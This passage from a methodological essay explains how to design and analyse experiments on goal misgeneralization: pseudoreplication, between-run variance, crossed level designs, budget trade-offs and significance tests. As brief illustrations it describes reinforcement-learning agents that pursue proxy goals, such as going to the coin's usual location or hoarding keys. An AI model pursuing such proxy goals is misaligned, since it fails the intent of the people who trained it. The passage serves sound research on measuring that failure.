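In the five-run experiment, between zero and five of the agents will favour the proxy, so the measured average will be close to 10%, 26%, 42%, 58%, 74% or 90%. A naive 95% confidence interval extends only about 1.4 percentage points on either side of that average, so it will practically never contain the true average of 50%.

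If every agent instead chose the proxy in half its episodes, ρ would be zero and the 5,000 episodes would count as 5,000 independent observations. Readers therefore need each run's rate to calculate the standard error.

A small ρ can still matter. *Cluster Unit Randomized Trials*, a teaching guide from the US National Institutes of Health, reports values of only 0.01 to 0.05 for trials in primary care and warns that some investigators have wrongly ignored clustering because the values looked negligible. With 100 pupils in each school and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is about 2. With 1,000 episodes per agent and the same ρ, it is about 11, so 5,000 episodes would give about as much information as 455 independent ones.

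### False alarms between identical arms

Error bars that are too small also produce false discoveries. Suppose a researcher compares a standard training procedure with a proposed remedy that has no effect. Each arm has three runs, and as before, each run is equally likely to produce an agent that chooses the proxy 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

The six runs have 64 equally likely outcomes. In 20 of them, both arms have the same number of agents that favour the proxy, so the numbers differ with probability 1 − 20/64, or 69%. A difference of one agent separates the arms' averages by about 27 percentage points. If each agent plays 1,000 episodes, this gap is more than 20 standard errors in an episode-level test, which would count as overwhelming evidence of an effect. In half of these false discoveries, the useless remedy appears to work.

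Running more episodes per agent makes false alarms more common. A standard test for comparing two proportions, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, finds a difference about 3% of the time with one episode per agent, about half the time with ten, and about 69% of the time with 100 or more. The extra episodes make the test better at detecting real differences among these six agents, but the remedy did not cause those differences.

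Hurlbert shows the same pattern with beetles. A researcher sprays one half of a field with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, but the two halves started with slightly different densities, 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. The chance of wrongly concluding that the herbicide had an effect is 6% with three samples from each half and 16% with 30, and it approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. If the researcher instead divides the field into many small plots and randomly chooses which to spray, the chance stays at 5% however many plots there are. Hurlbert suggests using this difference to recognize true replication.

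Training more agents does not help if the researcher still pools the episodes. With ten runs per arm, the two arms have unequal numbers of proxy-favouring agents 82% of the time. One extra proxy-favouring agent shifts an arm's average by only 8 points, but with 1,000 episodes per agent, that is more than 11 standard errors in the episode-level test. Hurlbert calls this sacrificial pseudoreplication, because the experiment has real replicates but the analysis ignores how much they vary.

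A single unusual unit can produce such a result. In another of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher asks whether foxes change the sex ratio of voles, using two plots for each condition. The share of males is 63% and 56% in the plots under one condition, and 60% and 43% in the plots under the other. After pooling the animals, the researcher compares 61% with 44% and gets a significant result. But almost all of the difference comes from one plot, which has 227 of the 303 animals.

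The spread between runs is a useful check, but a weak one with only a few runs. In the 90%/10% example, three runs all fall in the same group a quarter of the time, which makes the procedure look almost perfectly consistent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists averaging over three or five runs among the field's common errors, though it accepts that three are sometimes enough. It warns that a variance calculated from so few runs may be too low by chance.

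### Checkpoints, test shifts and repeated prompts

Researchers can mistake checkpoints, as well as episodes, for independent replicates. Checkpoints are copies of an agent, often saved at several points in one training run. If the agent already pursues the proxy goal at the first checkpoint, it will probably do so at later ones too. Hurlbert uses the term "temporal pseudoreplication" for treating successive measurements of one unit as independent replicates.

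Checkpoints are still useful for studying how a goal develops during training. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all 25 models. They also released 28 intermediate checkpoints from each of five runs to help researchers study how the models learn. These 140 checkpoints come from only five runs, so they add little information about the variation between seeds beyond what the five final models provide.

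Testing one agent on several kinds of distinguishing level does not create new replicates either. If a maze agent relies on the green colour channel, that will affect its choice in every test involving a green object. With 512 agents and 11 pairs of objects, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured 5,632 preferences but had only 512 runs. If a remedy is tested on a single agent, it may appear to work on all 11 tests because of chance in that agent's training run.

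Experiments on language models can also repeat the same prompt, and the answers can differ because the models usually choose each word partly at random. A hundred answers to one prompt show how often one model gives a certain kind of answer to that prompt, but not how it responds to other prompts, let alone how a model from another training run would respond.

An experimenter can tell real replicates from false ones by asking whether two measurements could have received different treatments. Two checkpoints of one run, or two answers from one model, could not have come from different training procedures, so they are not real replicates.

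### Claims about one agent and claims about a training method

Episodes are the right unit when the question is about one finished agent. A company about to release a model needs to know how that model behaves, and its customers will never use models trained from other seeds. If an agent pursues the proxy in 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn levels, the 95% confidence interval for its proxy-choice rate is about 88% to 92%. More training runs would not improve that estimate.

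Sellam and colleagues make the same distinction between claims about an artifact, meaning one trained model, and claims about the procedure that created it. They point out that most published results on BERT came from a few downloadable models. When they compared the original BERT with their 25 new versions, it scored within their range on most tasks, but it beat all 25 on the QQP task and did worse than they did on SQuAD, a question-answering test. They think chance and differences in the training set-up may each explain part of this. Either way, the original model's scores on those two tasks were a poor guide to what retraining would produce.

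The right thing to repeat therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the experimenter has to repeat |
|---|---|
| This agent usually pursues the proxy on levels of this kind | Levels and episodes |
| This agent pursues the proxy more often than that one | Levels and episodes, for both agents |
| This training procedure can produce an agent that pursues the proxy | Nothing beyond one well-tested agent |
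| This training procedure usually produces agents that pursue the proxy | Runs |
| This change to training makes the proxy less likely | Runs, with and without the change |

The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization needed to support only the third claim. A single competent agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end of the level is enough to show that the failure can happen.

Most mistakes come from testing a claim about particular trained models and then reporting a claim about the method that produced them. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) describes how this happens when researchers train one model with each of two learning methods. The first method's model may score significantly higher than the second's, yet lower than other models the second method could have produced. The significance test is valid for the two models but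 doesn't show which method is better.

The episode can be the experimental unit when a remedy acts on an already trained agent, such as letting it ask an expert for help. The experimenter can randomly choose which episodes include the option of help, so 1,000 episodes provide 1,000 independent assignments. The result still applies only to that agent. Lazic and colleagues distinguish a third kind of unit for this reason, the one the conclusion is about. If the conclusion is about agents in general, the experimenter needs several agents as well as many episodes.

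One run per arm is not enough, even when runs share the same code and network and earn almost the same training reward. Hurlbert discussed ecologists who used similarity to justify treating only one of two ponds or plots, after testing both and finding no significant difference. Two real ponds always differ in some way, so failing to find a difference mostly reflects how few samples the ecologists took. Similarity is an even weaker justification in goal misgeneralization experiments, because agents with different goals can earn the same training reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that an explanation of a model's behaviour may be true of one checkpoint but not hold after retraining with another seed.

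In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, Schank and Koehnle object that few methodological doctrines have had as much influence as pseudoreplication, yet it has received very little critical analysis. Twenty years after the original article, Hurlbert wrote that valid tests exist for certain experiments without replicated treatments. However that debate turns out, the variance formula applies whenever runs differ and the claim is about the procedure's average over all the runs it could produce.

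Training is sometimes so expensive that researchers can afford only one run per arm. Hurlbert accepts unreplicated experiments when replication costs too much or the researchers expect a very large effect. He praises studies that fertilized whole Canadian lakes as convincing, even though they had no replicate lakes and used almost no significance tests. Researchers with one large model per arm can likewise report how each model behaved and omit any p-value for the training method.

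## Separating variation between runs, environments and action sampling

The formula behind the design effect splits variation into a part between runs and a part within a run. The within-run part combines several effects. On some levels almost every agent pursues the proxy, on others only particular agents do, and an agent that samples its actions can behave differently on two attempts at the same level. Separating these effects shows whether more runs, more levels or more attempts would improve an experiment most.

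### Shared levels and fresh levels

Testing every agent on the same levels gives a crossed design, and the results fill a grid with one row per agent and one column per level. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used this design with 100 agents, each attempting the same 1,000 levels once. If the experimenter instead generates new levels for each agent, the design is nested.

In a nested design, each agent is tested on different levels, so researchers cannot tell whether an odd result came from a level that misleads all agents or from one agent's reaction to that level. A crossed design can separate the two because it tests every agent on the same levels. However, if those levels are unrepresentative, they affect every agent in the same way, so training more agents does not average the error out.

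Psychologists use crossed designs when all participants answer the same questions. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, an analysis of reasoning experiments, explains that researchers usually want to learn about syllogisms in general, not just the few they tested. They therefore have to treat the syllogisms, like the participants, as a sample from a larger population. Levels also have to be treated as a sample if the claim is about every level the generator could produce.

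### Four components of variance

Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the agent from run i pursues the proxy on level j. The variance of one episode's score, 1 for the proxy and 0 otherwise, has four components:

- V_run is the variance between agents in their average pᵢⱼ over all levels.
- V_level is the variance between levels in their average pᵢⱼ over all agents.
- V_interaction is the variance in pᵢⱼ that remains after allowing for both averages. It is large if different agents fall for the proxy on different levels.
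- V_sampling is the average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), the variation between repeated attempts by one agent at one level.

If R agents each play the same E levels K times, the variance of the arm's average score is:

V_run/R + V_level/E + V_interaction/(RE) + V_sampling/(REK)

Each variance component is divided by the number of independent draws the experiment makes of it. The experiment has R runs, E levels, RE run-level pairs and REK episodes.

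In the example of agents that choose the proxy either 90% or 10% of the time, the between-run variance was 0.16 and the within-run variance was 0.09. Suppose the 0.09 consists of 0.005 for levels, 0.02 for the interaction and 0.065 for sampling. With five runs, 1,000 levels and one attempt per level, the terms are as follows.

| Component | Variance of one episode | Divided by | Contribution to the variance of the average |
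|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.160 | 5 | 0.032000 |
| Level | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.000005 |
| Interaction | 0.020 | 5,000 | 0.000004 |
| Sampling | 0.065 | 5,000 | 0.000013 |
| Total | 0.250 | | 0.032022 |

The run term makes up 99.9% of the total, and the standard error is 0.179. Attempting every level ten times instead of once would add 45,000 episodes and leave the standard error at 0.179. Adding a sixth run would reduce it to 0.163.

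The level term matters when there are many runs and few levels. With 100 runs and only ten hand-built levels, it would be 0.0005 out of a total of about 0.0022, and adding runs would not reduce the level term.

For a fixed number of episodes, a new level is always at least as useful as another attempt at an old one, because it reduces the level and interaction terms as well as the sampling term. Repeated attempts still help to measure V_sampling separately. If the game has no randomness of its own and the agent always takes its most probable action, every attempt at a level has the same outcome and V_sampling is zero.

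### Comparing two arms on the same levels

Suppose the test set happens to contain many levels that tempt agents towards the proxy. Both arms will then have higher proxy-choice rates, but the difference between them need not change. If both arms have R runs and play the same levels, the level term cancels and the variance of the difference is:

2 × [V_run/R + V_interaction/(RE) + V_sampling/(REK)]

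Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses exams to explain the advantage of comparing candidates on the same questions. If one candidate scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's, the gap may only mean that last year's questions were easier. The same gap is stronger evidence that the candidates differ if both took the same exam.

In the five-run example, sharing levels between arms barely helps because the level term in the variance is already tiny. With 50 runs per arm and ten levels, sharing them would reduce the variance of the difference by about 13%. Either way, the experimenter only has to reuse the level seeds.

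A level's effect cancels only to the extent that it is the same in both arms. If an intervention works in open mazes but not in mazes with long corridors, the measured difference still depends on how many of each the test contains. The variance of that difference therefore includes a term for how much the intervention's effect varies between levels, divided by E. In a worked example from *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial for psychologists, participants account for 29% of the variance, test items for 6%, and differences between items in the size of the treatment effect for less than 0.1%. That last share could be much larger in another experiment.

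Reusing training seeds in both arms, by contrast, probably cancels little of the variation between runs. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained pairs of agents on simulated robot tasks. They started both members of each pair from the same initial weights and the same early experience but left the rest of training random. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, and two arms that train differently have even less in common. However, the study measured performance, and a proxy preference might depend more on the initial weights.

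### Measured shares

Bjorck and colleagues also derived a two-part version of the variance formula and estimated both parts from ten runs with ten test episodes each. The last column of the table gives the share of variance between runs, calculated from their estimates.

| Task | Variance between runs | Variance within runs | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 80,003 | 1,922 | 0.98 |
| Hopper | 9,774 | 451 | 0.96 |
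| Acrobot | 5,711 | 11,183 | 0.34 |
| Finger turn | 55,216 | 143,763 | 0.28 |
| Reacher | 35,232 | 176,212 | 0.17 |

All of these values came from one algorithm with the same settings, so ρ can depend heavily on the task. The researchers chose the five tasks with the most variable results, so the values are not typical. Even for Reacher, where ρ was lowest, testing on 100 episodes instead of 10 would reduce the standard error by a factor of only about 1.2.

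On the Walker task, much of the variance came from a few runs that never learned to walk. A goal misgeneralization study would have to classify such runs as incompetent to keep them from inflating its V_run. The researchers later modified the algorithm and reduced the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three, so an intervention can change V_run itself.

The example's between-run variance of 0.16 is large for reinforcement learning. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports the variance between seeds in how often agents reached an assigned goal. This variance averaged between 0.0025 and 0.0043 in four environments, which is a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points instead of 40. If V_run were 0.004, the run term for five runs would be 0.0008, and a test on only ten levels would add a level term of 0.0005, so the number of levels would matter. Success rates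 may be a poor guide to how much goals vary between runs, though, because training rewards success in every run but does not favour the intended goal over the proxy.

Experimenters with a crossed design can check quickly whether differences between runs carry over to new levels. They split the levels into two halves, calculate each agent's rate on both and correlate the two sets of rates. The expected correlation is:

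V_run / [V_run + (V_interaction + V_sampling/K)/(E/2)]

With the example values and 1,000 levels, the correlation between the two halves would be 0.999. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured this correlation for image classifiers. They trained ten networks per dataset, changing only the seed, and counted how many of 100 images each network could be proven to classify the same way after any small change to the image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the count had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 across seeds, even though the networks' accuracies differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The correlation between the halves was above 0.96 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on photographs of Mars that may show frost.

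The digit networks therefore differed in overall robustness, while much of the difference between the Mars networks depended on which images the researchers used. Both correlations are rough because they come from only ten networks, with 50 images in each half. If a proxy preference behaved like the Mars result, researchers would need many more levels to rank the agents.

Varying one factor at a time does not give these shares. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studied agents trained on reward functions written by a language model. The researchers fixed one reward function and trained with ten seeds, then fixed one seed and trained with ten reward functions. The variance from seeds came to between 124% and 440% of the total variance, which is impossible for a share. With one factor fixed, the measured variance includes the interaction at the fixed value, and that value may be unusual.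 The researchers therefore also trained every combination of five reward functions and five seeds. Similarly, testing many agents on one maze gives V_run plus any variance between agents that is specific to that maze.

### Estimating the components

The traditional method uses mean squares, which are averages of squared deviations scaled so that their expected values are simple sums of the components. For a crossed design with K attempts per cell, it has four steps.

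1. Calculate each agent's average, each level's average, the average in each cell of the grid and the overall average.
2. Calculate a mean square for each source of variation. For runs, add up the squared differences between the agents' averages and the overall average, multiply by EK and divide by R − 1. For levels, do the same with the level averages, but multiply by RK and divide by E − 1. For the interaction, take each cell average, subtract its agent's and its level's average, add back the overall average and square the result. Add these squares up, multiply by K and divide by (R − 1)(E − 1). For sampling, add up the squared differences between individual scores and their cell average, and divide by RE(K − 1).
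3. Compare the mean squares with their expected values. Sampling should give V_sampling, and the interaction should give V_sampling + K × V_interaction. Runs should give that same sum plus EK × V_run, and levels that sum plus RK × V_level.
4. Solve for the components by subtraction. For example, V_run is the mean square for runs minus the one for the interaction, divided by EK.

With the example values and one attempt per cell, the expected mean square is 160.085 for runs and 0.085 for the interaction, so V_run = (160.085 − 0.085)/1,000 = 0.16. The subtraction removes the differences between agents that chance in the test would produce even if V_run were zero.

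With one attempt per cell, the sampling mean square can't be calculated, and the 0.085 combines interaction and sampling. The psychology tutorial makes the same point about participants who see each item once, and sets the interaction to zero. Combining them doesn't affect the estimate of V_run, so an experimenter who only wants to know how much runs differ doesn't need repeated attempts.

The beta-binomial model is an alternative for counts out of a fixed number of episodes. It treats each agent's proxy-choice rate as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Given that rate, the number of proxy episodes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Software finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The average rate is α/(α + β), and ρ = 1/(α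 + β + 1).

An average of 0.5 with ρ = 0.64 corresponds to α = β = 0.28. When both parameters are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, so most agents are near one extreme or the other. The model can therefore describe a procedure that splits its agents between two goals, although it would put the clusters at 0% and 100% rather than at 10% and 90%. The basic version ignores levels, so it fits nested designs best.

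A logistic mixed model can handle levels and arms together. It describes the log-odds of the proxy, ln[p/(1 − p)], as a sum:

log-odds = baseline + effect of the arm + run effect + level effect + interaction

The model estimates the arm's fixed effect as a single number. It treats the run, level and interaction effects as random, each drawn from a normal distribution whose variance it estimates. Action sampling needs no separate term, because the probability already determines how much the outcomes vary.

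These variances are in log-odds, so they are not comparable with the components above. In log-odds, 90% is 2.2 and 10% is −2.2, so agents split evenly between the two have a variance of about 4.8, compared with 0.16 in probability. The effect of a log-odds step on probability also depends on the starting point. A step of 2.3 moves an agent from 50% to 91%, or from 99% to 99.9%.

Averages also differ between the probability and log-odds scales. Two agents with rates of 50% and 99% have an average rate of 74.5%, but converting their average log-odds back into a probability gives 91%. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, warn about this problem for averages from non-linear models in general. Putting the log-odds variances straight into the formula for the standard error of an arm's average rate would therefore give the wrong result. An experimenter can instead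 estimate V_run on the probability scale by simulating many runs from the fitted model, converting each to an average proxy-choice rate and calculating the variance of those rates.

### Why a few runs give a poor estimate of V_run

Five runs give only five values for estimating V_run, however many episodes each agent plays. If the agents' rates were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for V_run would have these limits.

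| Runs | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 1.6 |

When runs form clusters, the estimate of V_run can be close to zero by chance. Suppose one run in ten produces an agent that chooses the proxy 90% of the time, and the other nine produce agents that choose it 10% of the time. The true V_run is 0.058. In 59% of experiments with five runs, all five agents belong to the common group and the training procedure appears consistent.

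Oberpriller and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating plant heights on two to eight mountains, with 5,000 datasets for each number of mountains. With few mountains, many estimates of the variance between mountains were exactly zero and the rest were skewed. Discarding the zeros made the bias worse. They found that estimates became reasonably stable from about five mountains, and they recommend using at least eight.

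A zero estimate of the variance between runs is dangerous in a comparison of training methods. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* points out that a model whose group variance is estimated as zero is equivalent to one without groups. The software would then treat all the episodes as independent, even though the researcher included the run in the model to prevent that.

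Some ecologists are less worried about small numbers of groups. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simple simulations that having few groups did little harm to estimates of the effects ecologists usually care about. Oberpriller and colleagues also found that false-alarm rates could stay near the intended 5%, and they recommend treating the group as a fixed effect if its estimated variance is zero. But in their simulations, temperature varied within each mountain, so even a single mountain provided information about the effect of temperature. A training intervention is constant within a run, so an error in V_run directly affects the standard error of the intervention's effect, and a fixed effect for every run would leave no information for estimating the effect of the arm.

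Error bars for an average have the same weakness. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds in each of eight environments. Averaged over tasks, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

### Noise in language-model evaluations

Wang measured some of these components on a much larger scale, analysing more than 100,000 pairs of language models on tests of coding, mathematics and other skills. The analysis distinguished two sources of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, so it corresponds to V_sampling. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and for a single model it combines V_level and V_interaction. When two models are compared on the same questions, the level part cancels and only the interaction remains.

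For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated the smallest difference between two typical models that would reach p < 0.05.

| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 8 points |
| Paired by question, one answer each | 8 points |
| Paired by question, averaging many answers | 2 to 4 points |

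Averaging helps most in paired comparisons because prediction noise usually exceeds the data noise that remains after pairing. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, it was about a sixth of that from prediction noise for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Averaging the results from five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between these two runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

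The balance between data noise and prediction noise depends on the temperature, which controls how random the models' word choices are. On the coding test CRUXEval, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2, and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, where word choice is more random. Total noise hardly changed, as the arithmetic of right-or-wrong scores would suggest, because the total variance of one answer is p(1 − p) for average accuracy p, however it is split between the two.

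Wang also shows how to estimate noise more accurately from a few answers per question. A common method runs the whole test K times and calculates the variance of the K averages. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, this estimate of prediction noise was about 500 times as variable as one made by averaging the variance within each question. Estimating data noise requires a correction for small K, because leftover prediction noise makes questions look more different than they are. With five answers per question on MATH500, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

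None of this covers retraining. Wang notes that the question-by-question method works only if randomness affects each question independently, which is true of the seeds that determine a model's answers but not of training seeds, since one training seed can change many answers at once. In the maze example with 1,000 levels, treating the training seed's effect as independent across levels would give one agent's average a variance of (0.16 + 0.02 + 0.065)/1,000 = 0.000245. The correct variance is 0.16 + (0.02 + 0.065)/1,000, or about 0.16, roughly 650 times as large.

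Wang measured how often the usual significance test found a difference between two models that differed only in training seed. On HellaSwag, where models pick the best ending for a passage, it found differences less often than expected. On one question-answering test, it found them more often than chance would produce, so those models really differed. A significant difference between two models can therefore come from the seed alone.

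Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied when developers can use small models to predict which training data will work best for a large one. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints of one training run, divided by the average score. Its signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, also divided by the average.

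They compared small models trained on 25 different collections of text and checked whether their rankings held for models with a billion parameters. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio predicted how often the rankings agreed, with an R² of 0.63. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. Averaging the scores of several final checkpoints for both small and large models raised the agreement on a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

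To test whether measuring checkpoint noise could replace retraining, they trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Noise at the final checkpoints correlated with noise from initial weights (R² = 0.82), from data order (0.86) and between checkpoints over a whole run (0.95). They therefore adopted noise at the final checkpoints as their measure, since it doesn't require retraining.

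The correlations show that benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also tend to vary more between seeds, but they don't show that the two kinds of variation are equally large. If the variation between seeds were ten times the checkpoint noise on every benchmark, the correlation would still be perfect. The correlations also come from ordinary tests of ability. In a goal misgeneralization experiment, an agent that settled on the proxy early could have almost no checkpoint noise, even if half the other seeds had produced agents with the intended goal.

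Heineman and colleagues' method also omits variation from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. Wang criticizes training curves for this reason. Heineman and colleagues point out that a benchmark can have little statistical noise from its questions and still vary a lot between checkpoints, as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, does. Both criticisms are correct, but an experimenter who used both methods on a single run per arm would still have no estimate of V_run.

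### Dividing a fixed budget between runs and episodes

Episodes are cheap but not free, so at some point the compute would be better spent on another run. Suppose a training run costs c, an episode costs s and the experimenter has a total budget T. With m episodes per run, the budget pays for R = T/(c + sm) runs. If B is the variance between runs and W the variance within them, the variance of the average is:

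(B + W/m) / R = (B + W/m)(c + sm) / T

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on m. One is Bsm, the cost of having fewer runs, and it grows with m. The other is Wc/m, the remaining episode noise, and it shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so m² = (c/s)(W/B). Since W/B = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the best number of episodes per run is:

m = √[(c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

A'Hern (2021), in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, applies this formula to medical studies. He credits it to van Breukelen and Candel, who published it for trials that randomize whole groups of patients. In one example, recruiting a subject costs 60 units and taking a measurement costs 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per subject. When total costs are calculated directly, four measurements per subject is the cheapest option at 8,400 units, compared with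 8,640 for three and 12,180 for one.

The 30-hour runs of Langosco and colleagues took 108,000 GPU-seconds each. If an episode took one GPU-second (an illustrative figure) and ρ were 0.64, the best number of episodes per run would be √(108,000 × 0.5625), or about 246. For the 40-minute runs of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, it would be about 37.

The exact value of m matters little when training runs take a lot of compute. The table shows how much larger the variance would be at other values of m than at the best one, with the same total budget.

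| Episodes per run | 30-hour runs | 40-minute runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% larger | 52% larger |
| 10 | 5% larger | 3% larger |
| 100 | 0.2% larger | 2% larger |
| 1,000 | 0.5% larger | 38% larger |
| 10,000 | 9% larger | 5 times as large |

The compute an episode takes depends on its length, so measuring it is better than guessing. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each agent for 10 million steps, and a trained agent reached an object in about four steps. If a test step takes as much compute as a training step, a training run takes as much as 2.5 million test episodes, and the formula gives about 1,200 episodes per run for the same ρ. Their choice of 1,000 levels was therefore reasonable.

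The formula is for estimating an average as precisely as possible. An experimenter may need more episodes than it gives to show that a particular agent exceeds a cut-off, or to find a rare kind of level on which the agent fails. When ρ is very small, the formula also gives many episodes from very few runs, but an experimenter needs several runs to know that ρ is small.

### Many levels of one game

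A level generator can supply thousands of mazes for one game, but they all have the same objects, controls and rules, and usually the same connection between the intended goal and the proxy. Sampling more mazes makes a result more precise for that game but doesn't show whether an intervention would work in another.

Langosco and colleagues studied proxies that arose in different ways. In CoinRun, the agent learned to go where the coin usually was. In Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained with many chests and few keys. When the researchers tested it with many keys and few chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

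Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent in Keys and Chests may have learned to value keys because keys were more frequent than the reward and correlated with it. Moving the coin during CoinRun training breaks the link between the coin and its location, but moving the keys and chests would not make the agent value keys less. An intervention that eliminated goal misgeneralization in 10,000 CoinRun levels could therefore have no effect in Keys and Chests.

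The game is another layer of the experimental design. If an intervention's effect varies between games with variance V_game, and researchers test G randomly chosen games, the variance of the estimated average effect includes V_game/G. With one game, all of V_game remains and cannot be estimated, however many runs and levels the experiment has. In practice, researchers pick games by hand, often because they expect to see the failure there, so even several games are not a random sample. It is safer to report the effect in each game separately. Fine-tuned language models can have a comparable extra layer, because many runs may share one pretrained model.

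Effects in reinforcement learning often differ between tasks. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse et al., 2026) compared variants of a standard learning algorithm on 14 tasks, using roughly 27,000 training runs. One change improved performance, most clearly on tasks with continuous actions, such as moving simulated robots. A study limited to games with a few discrete moves might have found the change less useful.

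Researchers who can train 20 runs per arm could train them all in one game or train five in each of four games. If V_run is 0.16 in every game, variation between runs gives the difference between arms a standard error of about 0.13 with all 20 runs in one game. With five runs in each of four games, the standard error is the same for the average difference across those games, but about 0.25 for the difference in each game. The four-game design is better for a claim about games in general, but it would often miss a game in which the intervention fails.

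## Testing an intervention with a handful of training runs

The simplest valid way to compare two training methods is to calculate one proxy-choice rate for each agent, then compare the rates between the two arms.

Medical statisticians call this a cluster-level analysis and use it for trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022) simulated such trials with yes-or-no outcomes and 8 to 30 clusters in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*. A t-test that gave every cluster equal weight had an acceptable false-positive rate in more than 97% of their scenarios. But their highest intraclass correlation was 0.1 and none of their cluster distributions had two peaks, so the result is only partly reassuring for agents that split between two goals.

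Weighting agents equally also makes sense when some have fewer usable episodes, for example because the experimenter dropped unsolvable mazes. The most efficient weight for a run with m episodes is proportional to m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With ρ = 0.64, this gives an agent with 1,000 episodes less than 0.1% more weight than an agent with 500, whereas pooling the episodes would give it twice as much.

### Rates or classifications

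The experimenter can compare the rates at which agents choose the proxy, or first classify each agent as pursuing the proxy or not and then compare the counts. Comparing rates requires no cut-off and can show a partial improvement. Suppose five control agents choose the proxy in 85% to 95% of episodes, and five agents trained with the intervention do so in 55% to 70%. The rates show a moderate reduction, but the counts depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, all ten agents count as pursuing the proxy, so the intervention appears to have no effect. With a cut-off of 75%, all five control agents and none of the five others count as pursuing it, so the intervention appears to have worked completely.

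Classification works better when agents form two clear groups. The experimenter should choose the cut-off before seeing the results, for instance halfway between the floor and ceiling of the scale. Otherwise they can easily try several cut-offs and keep the most favourable.

Agents near the cut-off are hard to classify even with many episodes. An agent measured at 51% over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so it could easily land on the other side of the cut-off if measured again. A study with several such agents should report a middle category and base its main statistical test on the rates.

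Incompetent agents need a separate category. Suppose each arm has ten runs. In the control arm, six agents pursue the proxy and four pursue the intended goal. In the intervention arm, two pursue the proxy, five pursue the intended goal, and three can't play the game. Excluding the incompetent agents, proxy adoption falls from 60% to 29%. But the intervention may just have made three agents incompetent that would otherwise have pursued the proxy, and only one more agent pursues the intended goal. A better main outcome is whether a run produces a competent agent that pursues the intended goal, because an intervention can't improve that figure by making agents incompetent.

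### Welch's t-test on clustered rates

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two averages by a standard error based on the spread within each arm, and it does not assume that the arms have equal spread. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) compared it with five other tests in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, using normal, skewed and two-peaked data and 192 real training runs of each of two algorithms. They recommend Welch's test because it gave fewer false alarms than the others at similar power. Its false-alarm rate was still slightly too high for two-peaked data with fewer than ten runs, and about 10% in some comparisons with skewed data. They therefore suggest a stricter threshold, such as p < 0.01.

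A stricter significance threshold doesn't help if the clusters are tight. In the earlier example of a useless remedy with three runs per arm, chance alone puts three proxy-favouring agents in one arm and none in the other 3% of the time (2 of the 64 possible outcomes). If the rates within each arm have a standard deviation of one percentage point, Welch's test then gives a p-value below 0.0000001, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the remedy had an effect with a threshold of either 0.05 or 0.001.

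If every agent in one arm scores 100% and every agent in the other scores 0%, the estimated standard error is zero and the test statistic is undefined.

Rank tests such as the Mann–Whitney test, which use only the order of the scores, are not a safe substitute. When Colas and colleagues compared two-peaked distributions with the same centre but different spreads, these tests had a false positive rate above 10% at every sample size.

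### Exact tests and the smallest possible p-value

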